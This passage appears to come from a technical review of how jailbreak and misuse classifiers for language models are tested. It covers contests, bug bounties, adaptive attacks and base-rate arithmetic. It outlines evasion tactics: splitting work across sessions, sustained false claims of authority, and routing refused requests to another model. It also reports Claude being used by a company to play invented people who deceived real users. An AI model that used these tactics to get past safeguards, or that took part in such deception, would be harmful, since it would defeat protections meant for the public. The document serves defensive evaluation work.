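Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their detector, retrained weekly, caught 99.8 percent of the human-written jailbreaks in their main dataset at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tested it on two families of automatically generated attack that the dataset didn't contain. It caught 10 percent of one family and 14 percent of the other, counting only prompts that drew a harmful answer from the model. These prompts came from just 32 and 24 distinct attacks, but the gap is too large for sample size to explain. Piet and colleagues had left these families out of the dataset because they are costly and require expertise, and so are less common in practice. If so, the test used harder attacks than most real attackers would have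 attempted at the time.

The two studies are consistent, because "a new style" can mean a small step from the training data or a large one. The number of families tested matters too. If future attack styles were a random draw from the same population as the four in the leakage test, and the detector caught all four, the calculation behind the rule of three would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 53 percent on the share of styles that would defeat it. Half of all new styles could therefore still work. Future styles aren't a random draw, however, since people tend to abandon styles that have stopped working.

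*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* compared 18 defences and found that simple baselines could compete with many of the most advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks. A high score on familiar styles of attack may therefore not be a good reason to prefer a more complex classifier.

In the test by date, Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months. Weekly retraining kept the miss rate at about 0.3 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, even though the labels after the first month came from the detector itself. Retraining worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. The retrained detector failed on the two automated families, so its good record over ten months is weak evidence that it would catch attacks after a sudden change of style.

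Training a detector on earlier attacks and testing it on later ones comes closest to an operator's situation, because an operator can only train on past attacks. But the result covers only one period. The people who wrote the jailbreaks of 2023 were trying to get past that year's chatbots, not this detector, and attackers who can see a detector's responses may change their methods faster.

### Prompts collected from users and forums

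The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' dataset are partly reconstructed, although the researchers describe the dataset as real user interactions. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers took 76 templates from archived copies of the site and drew ten samples for each day. On average, half of the draws favoured templates with many votes, and the other half favoured those gaining votes quickly. Each template had a blank for the harmful request, which the researchers filled from other datasets. People did share these templates, but a model of user behaviour determines how often each one appears and what it asks for.

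Most of the remaining prompts come from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks, of which they kept about 900. The rejected prompts included role-play scenarios written for one purpose, harmless prompts, and instructions to the reader. JailbreakHub's labels weren't wrong for its own purpose, which wasn't to train detectors, but a tester who used them unchanged would have counted many harmless prompts as misses.

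The 19,650 benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot. To find hidden jailbreaks, the researchers ran each prompt through a model, used a moderation tool to flag toxic answers, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced them. They found 54 jailbreaks. This search can't find jailbreaks that failed against their model or harmful requests whose answers looked harmless, so some of the prompts labelled benign may be misuse.

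Forum collections contain only the jailbreaks that people chose to publish, and they rarely record whether anyone used a jailbreak to do harm. Chat logs are better evidence of how ordinary users write, so they are useful for measuring false alarms. However, they cover only one service's users and don't show what those users intended.

### An open competition

Competitions give testers attacks from many people and a record of which ones worked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 registered participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message, producing 208,095 different prompts. These are prompt injections from an outsider rather than a user's requests for forbidden help, so the detection rates don't transfer to an access-control classifier, but the comparison between invented and human attacks is still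 informative.

At most 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on earlier tool-use benchmarks, which mostly rely on fixed templates. When the organisers replayed the contest attacks against it, 22.8 percent succeeded. The different task may explain some of the gap, but the low rates on templates were clearly a poor guide to how often attacks written by several hundred people would succeed.

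The contest had two phases, and in the second the organisers blocked close copies of earlier attacks. An older text classifier caught 60.4 percent of the working attacks from the first phase and 42.5 percent of those from the second. A newer version's detection rate fell from 67.8 to 48.7 percent. The rate for a language model acting as judge fell only from 99.4 to 96.5 percent, and the rate for a detector that reads a model's activations rose from 76.1 to 89.6 percent. The later attacks were harder for some kinds of detector to catch, but not for all.

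Fewer than 1 percent of the submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. Submissions that escaped detection triggered the email tool about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for those that a detector caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the attack's goal. A test that counts every undetected prompt as a successful attack would miss this trade-off and understate how well the classifier prevents misuse.

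The participants competed for prizes, could read published descriptions of the defences, and faced no penalty for failure. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a determined and well-informed attacker, but not for a typical criminal, who may know less and risks losing their account.

### What developers' threat reports describe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations have little in common with a list of single prompts.

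A group in Yemen developing guided weapons split its software work across many sessions and hid the software's purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. A procurement manager in Moscow sought goods for Russian defence customers through requests for quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says each request looked mundane by itself. A classifier that judges one message at a time could stop these requests only by also blocking ordinary purchasing staff.

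In another case, a company ran dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A tester who added one of these exchanges to a test set could not label it well, because the fraud was in what the company told its customers.

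The accounts differed just as much from simulated ones. One was a relay through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In another case, a political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using access keys stolen from legitimate customers. If a classifier's input included the user's history, that history would have mixed unrelated customers' activity in the first case and might have been an innocent company's in the second.

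Some operations also used several AI systems. If Claude would refuse a request, one platform for life-science researchers sent it to a competitor's model instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise says that misuse is seldom limited to one platform, and that some actors use different models for different stages of their work. A test of a single classifier stops at the refusal, so it doesn't show whether the user could then get help from another model.

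A real attacker can maintain a false claim of authority for much longer than a test prompt that makes the claim only in its opening phrase. Google describes someone who, after Gemini declined a request, posed as a participant in a security competition for several weeks.

The biology cases involve users with more expertise than most testers have. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on avian influenza. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, which is some evidence that the classifiers worked outside a test. Two projects on toxins went largely unblocked because the classifiers were designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the cases aren't confirmed examples of misuse that a classifier should have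 blocked.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80 percent had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The median account had used the model for 16 attack techniques. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score (a correlation of 0.28), so a test that simulated only experts would leave out many users who worry investigators.

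These figures describe only the accounts that Guru and colleagues selected, which had enough recorded detail to classify the techniques. Long sessions with a coding tool probably leave more detail than a few questions in a chat window, which would raise both the 80 percent and 16 percent figures. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

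### Misuse that nobody found

Threat reports can establish that a pattern of misuse exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because a case has to be noticed first. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model within a single session and another 1,000 spread their work over many. If the company detects 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, it will record 900 single-session cases and 300 multi-session cases. Multi-session misuse will then make up a quarter of the recorded cases, although it accounts for half of the actual ones. The choice of cases for publication can distort the picture in the other direction. Anthropic says that its case studies are notable and novel rather than typical, and a plain request that a classifier blocked at once is unlikely to be chosen.

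Forum collections and chat logs don't identify attacks made through private requests that look legitimate, because these requests are either missing from both sources or recorded as benign. Contest organisers know about every attack, but only because the participants agreed to take part.

Cases found in other ways give some idea of what a company's own detection misses. Anthropic also learns of misuse from intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations of computer break-ins, which can start with the victim.

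If a company published how it found each case, others could roughly estimate the total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from how many animals they catch twice. If internal detection finds *a* cases, outside sources find *b*, and *c* cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. With 80 internal cases, 20 external ones and 10 in both, the estimate is 160, including 70 that neither source found. The formula assumes that the two sources find cases independently. Conspicuous operations are probably easier for both to find, which would make the estimate too low.

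## Tests in which the attacker responds to the gate

An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to decide what to try next, so a gate's score on a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure how well it resists such an attacker.

### The average and the worst case

Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that prompt *x* gets a harmful answer past the gate. A fixed test on *n* harmful prompts estimates an average:

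average miss rate = [*s*(*x*₁) + … + *s*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*.

An adaptive attacker follows a strategy *a*, which covers what to send first and how to change it after each response. Let *S*(*a*) be the probability that the strategy eventually gets the answer, and *c*(*a*) its cost in time, money and accounts. Against attackers with a budget *B*, the relevant measure is

worst-case success(*B*) = max *S*(*a*), over all strategies with *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*.

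Suppose a gate misses 100 of 10,000 test prompts, and all 100 share one style of wording. The average miss rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who discovers that style may get through nearly every time. As in BELLS, changing the tester's mix of attacks can change the average but not the worst case.

Nobody can calculate the worst case directly, because that would require listing every possible attack strategy. Red-teaming finds the best strategy that someone tried, which gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. A claim about the worst case also needs to state the attacker's budget, because an attacker with unlimited time and money could probably defeat any gate.

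### Many attempts at a low success rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
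| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger if the gate treats similar requests alike. Suppose the average is 1 percent because the gate always lets through one request in 100 and always blocks the other 99. Someone who sends the same request 300 times then has a 1 percent chance of success, rather than the 95 percent the formula gives.

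The formula understates the danger if attackers learn. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise the chance by a tenth of a percentage point on the next attempt. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.8 percent, compared with 63 percent if the attacker learns nothing. Attackers can also learn from one another, so a jailbreak that one person finds after a thousand attempts may work on someone else's first attempt.

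*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which made it possible to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. The method should work best when later queries resemble the earlier ones, but an attacker who reacts to refusals will send different ones.

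Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If an operator closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 5 percent chance per account and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. The protection then depends on how hard it is to open another account.

Red-teamers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues propose two tests. In the main one, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. In the second, another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the second team couldn't use.

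### Published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

Fixed tests have remained a poor guide since then. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let adaptive ones succeed up to 50 percent of the time. The comparison used 40 cases per model, drawn from those where the model was vulnerable, so 50 percent is not an estimate for all cases. Each success rate is also the highest among several attacks, so it is closer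 to a worst case than to an average.

An adaptive test can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences against inputs altered to make a model misclassify them, even though the developers had tried to evaluate these defences with adaptive attacks. Developers who test their own defence may overlook the same weakness when they build it and again when they attack it. For this reason, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards. They also give the red team extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make.

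### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen user messages and model responses, and block restricted content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. It has published results for several versions, and readers can easily attribute one version's results to another.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, through HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417),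 though this may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports.

Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak was considered universal only if it got the model to answer all ten questions.

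None of the 113 reports did so. Nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. At the stricter standard of matching the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining reports. The questions differed a lot in difficulty. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest one, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

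Some of these successes may be less serious than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automated grading, and judged many of the answers much less useful than their scores implied. On the other hand, they didn't count one apparent universal jailbreak against the classifiers after finding that it depended on a fault in the surrounding software, though a real attacker could exploit such a fault too.

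The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its resistance to attackers is therefore weak evidence that a gate people would be willing to use would also resist them.

Sharma and colleagues used the bounty results in a simple model of a harmful process with many steps. A step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent with a partial one. Based on the best participant, they assumed that an attacker gets full answers for 60 percent of steps and partial answers for the rest, which makes the average success rate 77 percent per step. For a 50-step process, they report that the classifiers reduce the chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000. (The averages alone give (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000.)

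This large reduction depends on the attacker trying each step only once. If the attacker notices failures and can make up to three independent tries at each step, the classifiers lower the chance of finishing from 99 percent to about 54 percent, a reduction of less than half. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and say that real non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions.

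### The deployable version and the public demonstration

The deployable version used smaller classifiers, a different set of rules that covered chemical weapons, and thresholds chosen to limit false alarms. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of real traffic. The researchers tested it with generated attacks instead of a bounty. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that 86 percent of 10,000 generated jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

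The researchers removed prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from an unrestricted model, so the 86 percent applies only to attacks that already worked on some model. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly based on performance on their jailbreak dataset, which may make the 4.4 percent slightly optimistic.

The 4.4 percent is an average, so it doesn't show how well an adaptive attacker would do. If someone drew prompts at random from this pool and the attempts were independent, 16 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one harmful answer. But no single method of disguise in the test got answers to all ten questions, so the classifier did better against universal jailbreaks than the average suggests.

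Sharma and colleagues also found that improved classifiers did better than the prototype on a sample of prompts from the bounty. But participants had written those prompts to get past the prototype, so this was another fixed test for the improved classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that it may not be representative.

In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, people could attack a version of the classifier built to prevent misuse involving chemical weapons. The demonstration had eight questions, and Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least the first. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

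| | Prototype | Deployable version | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 183 active participants over two months | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants in a week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | Automated | 3,700 hours |
| Success criterion | One jailbreak answers ten questions | A prompt gets a harmful answer | One jailbreak answers eight questions |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

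The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

These advantages may explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty didn't, but the prototype was also much stricter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports the fall from 86 to 4.4 percent and mentions a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". The two-month bounty had found none, so this presumably refers to the demonstration.

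### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report bounties on four systems. The first is their own implementation of the previous generation. The second replaces its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. The third saves money by screening everything with a cheap classifier and using a stronger one to check what the first flags. The fourth, the production system, screens with a linear probe and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

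Each bounty had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
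| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The zeros differ slightly in meaning. For the production system, no jailbreak answered all eight questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. For the two-stage system, the paper claims only that none answered all eight with detail similar to the unguarded model's, which is an easier standard for a gate to meet.

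Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system.

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is more robust. If it and the previous generation had the same true rate per attempt, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but participants averaged more than 100 per hour, so many were probably small variations on one another, and the real uncertainty is larger.

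The bounties also differed. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. They also stopped charging attempts against a limited credit. The better rewards and information should have made success more likely, but free attempts may have encouraged people to make more attempts with less thought, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

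### What an unsuccessful search shows

How far "none found" should reassure a developer depends on how likely the search was to find a jailbreak if there was one. Let π be the estimated probability, before the search, that a universal jailbreak exists within the attackers' budget, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

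π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*).

If π is 90 percent, an unsuccessful search reduces the estimate to 31 percent when *d* is 95 percent, but only to 82 percent when *d* is 50 percent.

The bounty on the previous generation, which produced four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, gives a rough estimate of *d*. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts on the production system would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32 percent of the time. The search therefore had roughly a two-thirds chance of finding a universal jailbreak if the new system was no better than the old one. Finding none is some evidence of improvement, but a developer who started at 90 percent should still be at about 74 percent.

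The length of a test also affects what it finds. If Anthropic had closed its demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody got through all eight questions. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks in the production system at a constant rate per hour. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 580 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of testing would find about 17, and visitors of all kinds spent more than 10,000 hours on the 2025 demonstration in a single week.

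The testers' skill may matter more than the number of hours they spend. The bounty's 569,000 attempts produced no jailbreak that got every question answered in similar detail, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested safeguards with leading companies, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates them against the best defended systems.

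Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. The prototype bounty paid a total of $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour, which is little for an experienced security researcher. It also paid for half-detailed answers, so participants had no financial reason to look for a more powerful attack. Sharma and colleagues mention this as a limitation. The later bounties paid extra for more detailed answers.

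Testers generally had better access than real attackers would. Participants in the prototype bounty received a description of the system and could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A novice attacker would usually have neither advantage. This makes an unsuccessful search more reassuring, but a real group might have advantages the testers lacked, such as months of time or stolen accounts.

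The success criterion limits the claim too. Testers may find no universal jailbreak but still get single questions answered many times, and one answer may be all that somebody with expertise needs. The criterion also varies between testers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A jailbreak that worked on seven of eight questions would meet that criterion, but not the one in Anthropic's bounties.

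The evidence on the production system therefore supports roughly the claim that, in 1,736 hours, bounty participants who were offered up to $35,000 and given helpful information about the grading did not find a single jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Far more evidence would be needed to show that no such jailbreak exists.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Developers can reply that they never claimed to stop every attack. Anthropic says that its classifiers may not prevent every universal jailbreak, but that finding one takes far more effort when they are in use. On this view, a gate can still work when some attacks succeed, as long as a successful attack takes more effort than most misusers are willing to make.

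There is good evidence that jailbreaks now take more effort to find. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, and needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier one and over seven hours in the later one. AISI expects that a novice would take much longer. It also found that systems were often much less well defended against other kinds of misuse, so the increase doesn't apply to everything a gate is supposed to block.

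FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. In its July 2026 tests, it found none costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had one that cost under $300 to find. The figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold, and FAR.AI warns that a model with no known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

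A jailbreak can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions and found that accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. A novice who can't recognise the wrong answers would fail more often as a result. The researchers expect, though, that attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

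The weakness of the argument from attacker effort is that only the first attacker has to do all the work. If a skilled attacker spends 30 hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next user may need only a few minutes. The gate then protects people only if the developer finds the jailbreak and fixes the problem quickly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red-teamers should keep working after release, search for jailbreaks that others have shared, and have money to buy them where a novice could. The relevant measure is then the time and money needed to discover a jailbreak or to get one from somebody else, whichever is lower.

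Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because a novice would need a long time to carry out the harmful project. A developer who promised to restore the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. A one-month response would be too slow for harm that somebody could cause within a few days, and the researchers leave that case as an open problem.

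## Rare misuse and false alarms in real traffic

Harmful prompts often make up around half of a test set, but misuse is probably a tiny share of production traffic. Precision, the share of blocked requests that were misuse, would therefore be much lower in production than in the test, even if the classifier's false positive and false negative rates stayed the same.

### One gate, two base rates

Suppose a classifier blocks 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it blocks 950 harmful prompts and 10 legitimate ones, so its precision is about 99 percent.

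An operator then puts the gate on a service where 10 requests in a million are misuse. The gate catches 9.5 of these on average, but it also blocks 1 percent of the other 999,990 requests, or about 10,000. It therefore blocks about 1,050 legitimate requests for every misuse request it stops, which is a precision of about 0.1 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of misuse the gate catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

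precision = *tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A block multiplies the odds that a request is misuse by *t*/*f*, which is 95 for this gate. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1 on the test set, and from about 1:100,000 to about 1:1,050 on the live service.

By the same formula, reducing false alarms would raise precision more than catching more misuse would. If the gate caught all misuse instead of 95 percent, its precision on the live service would rise only from 0.095 to 0.100 percent. Cutting false alarms to 0.05 percent of legitimate requests would raise it to about 1.9 percent, which is still low. For half of the blocked requests to be misuse, the gate could make no more than about one false alarm per 105,000 legitimate requests.

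Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, because attacks are very rare among the events it examines.

Ten in a million is only an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Misuse requests per million | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.05% false alarms |
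|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 95% |
| 500,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A gate with low precision can still be worth using. At 1.9 percent precision, the gate blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each misuse request it blocks, which is worthwhile if letting the misuse through would do more than 53 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate request. That seems likely for help with a biological weapon but doubtful for help with a spam email. An operator may deliberately accept many false alarms, as Anthropic did with the wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5. But if the operator bans every user whose request the gate blocks, nearly all the banned users will be innocent at this level of precision.

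False alarms also add up for each user. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 legitimate requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one refusal when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance when it is 0.05 percent.

### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Many studies summarise a classifier's performance by its AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. A classifier with a high AUC can still be useless in deployment. Suppose 1 percent of benign prompts score higher than every malicious prompt, and the other 99 percent score lower than every malicious prompt. The AUC is 0.99. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1 percent of benign prompts has to set the threshold above the score of every malicious prompt, so the classifier catches no misuse.

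A gate with a lower AUC can be much better. If 80 percent of harmful prompts score above every legitimate prompt and the rest are indistinguishable from legitimate ones, the AUC is only 0.90, but the gate catches at least 80 percent of misuse however low the false-alarm limit is.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) draws this distinction between ranking prompts well and making good decisions at a threshold. Akinrele and Gowda compared several kinds of detector on familiar and unfamiliar data, averaging over three ways of splitting the data. The best detector depended on the test. Transformer models, a family that includes BERT, did best on familiar data and on the main unfamiliar set, but a simpler model based on the words in the prompt remained competitive on a harder benchmark. Adding explicit signs of an attack, such as a prompt that tries to redefine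 the model's role, helped at low false-alarm rates in some of the harder settings.

They also discuss calibration, which is how closely a classifier's scores match real frequencies. A poorly calibrated gate may score attacks higher than most ordinary prompts but still score many of those attacks below a cautious operator's threshold.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) report that, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1 percent, their detector caught 65.3 percent of attacks and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4 percent. Like Akinrele and Gowda, they study prompt injections, not users' requests for forbidden help, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If one request in 1,000 contained an attack, about 40 percent of their detector's alarms and 9 percent of PromptGuard's would be correct. At ten attacks per million requests, only about 0.65 percent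 of their detector's alarms would be correct.

The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate depends on which legitimate prompts the test includes. Jacob and colleagues included ordinary chatbot conversations because these make up most of what a detector screens when it covers all of a provider's traffic. But they used only the first message of each conversation, and they removed toxic messages from one of their two main chat collections. Real users send toxic messages, and if the detector flags those, its false-alarm rate will be higher on live traffic.

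### Fixing the threshold before the test

A tester who chooses the threshold after looking at the test scores can get almost any measured false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 legitimate prompts and sets the threshold just above the highest score, so the measured rate is zero. If the next legitimate prompt comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 0.1 percent. On live traffic, that would mean about 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate requests.

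Testers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of prompts and then measuring both error rates on another, with the threshold unchanged. The second set has to be large. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 benign prompts in BELLS-O, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean a precision of 0.1 percent on the service above. To support an upper bound of 0.05 percent, a tester would need about 6,000 independent legitimate prompts with no false alarms.

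Even a threshold fixed in advance may refuse a different share of conversations on other traffic. Anthropic's researchers calibrated two versions of Constitutional Classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot log. On Anthropic's own production traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues, one version refused 0.073 percent and the other 0.038 percent. Both rates were conveniently below the target, but one was almost twice the other, and nobody could have learned this from WildChat alone.

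Tuning other settings on the test set can also bias the results. In one analysis, the same researchers combined two classifiers and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. The bias is probably small, because they tuned a single number on about 7,000 exchanges and equal weights did almost as well. It could be serious with dozens of settings or only a few hundred prompts.

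### Running a gate silently on live requests

Live traffic provides representative legitimate prompts. In a shadow deployment, the gate scores real exchanges and the operator records what it would have blocked, but users still get their answers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The gate flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

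This figure is useful even if nobody labels a single query. The flag rate is

*r* = *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*),

the sum of correct blocks and false alarms. Neither part can be negative, so when misuse is rare the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05 percent. If misuse made up 10 queries in a million, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false alarms. On the other hand, if a substantial share of the flags were correct, the false-alarm rate would be lower than 0.05 percent and misuse would be more common than ten in a million. The flag rate alone can't separate these cases, but reviewers could do so by reading a few hundred flagged queries.

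The paper compares this 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier deployable version. The apparent sevenfold improvement rests on two slightly different measures. The 0.38 percent was an increase in refusals, which leaves out requests the model would have refused anyway, while the 0.05 percent counts everything the gate flagged.

The new design also seems to explain little of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38 percent. The researchers' own implementation of the previous generation refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and their two intermediate designs refused 0.038 and 0.036 percent, less than the final system. Different thresholds, training or traffic may account for most of the fall. The final system did achieve a low refusal rate with much less computation.

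A low average refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe, the kind of classifier they use as a first screen, flagged benign scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Wybitul's keyword search found pathogen-related biology in 0.85 percent of Claude conversations. If all the flags fell on such traffic, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean refusing about 6 percent of it. The real figure is probably lower, because the gate also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear topics, but a virologist should still expect a refusal rate far above the average.

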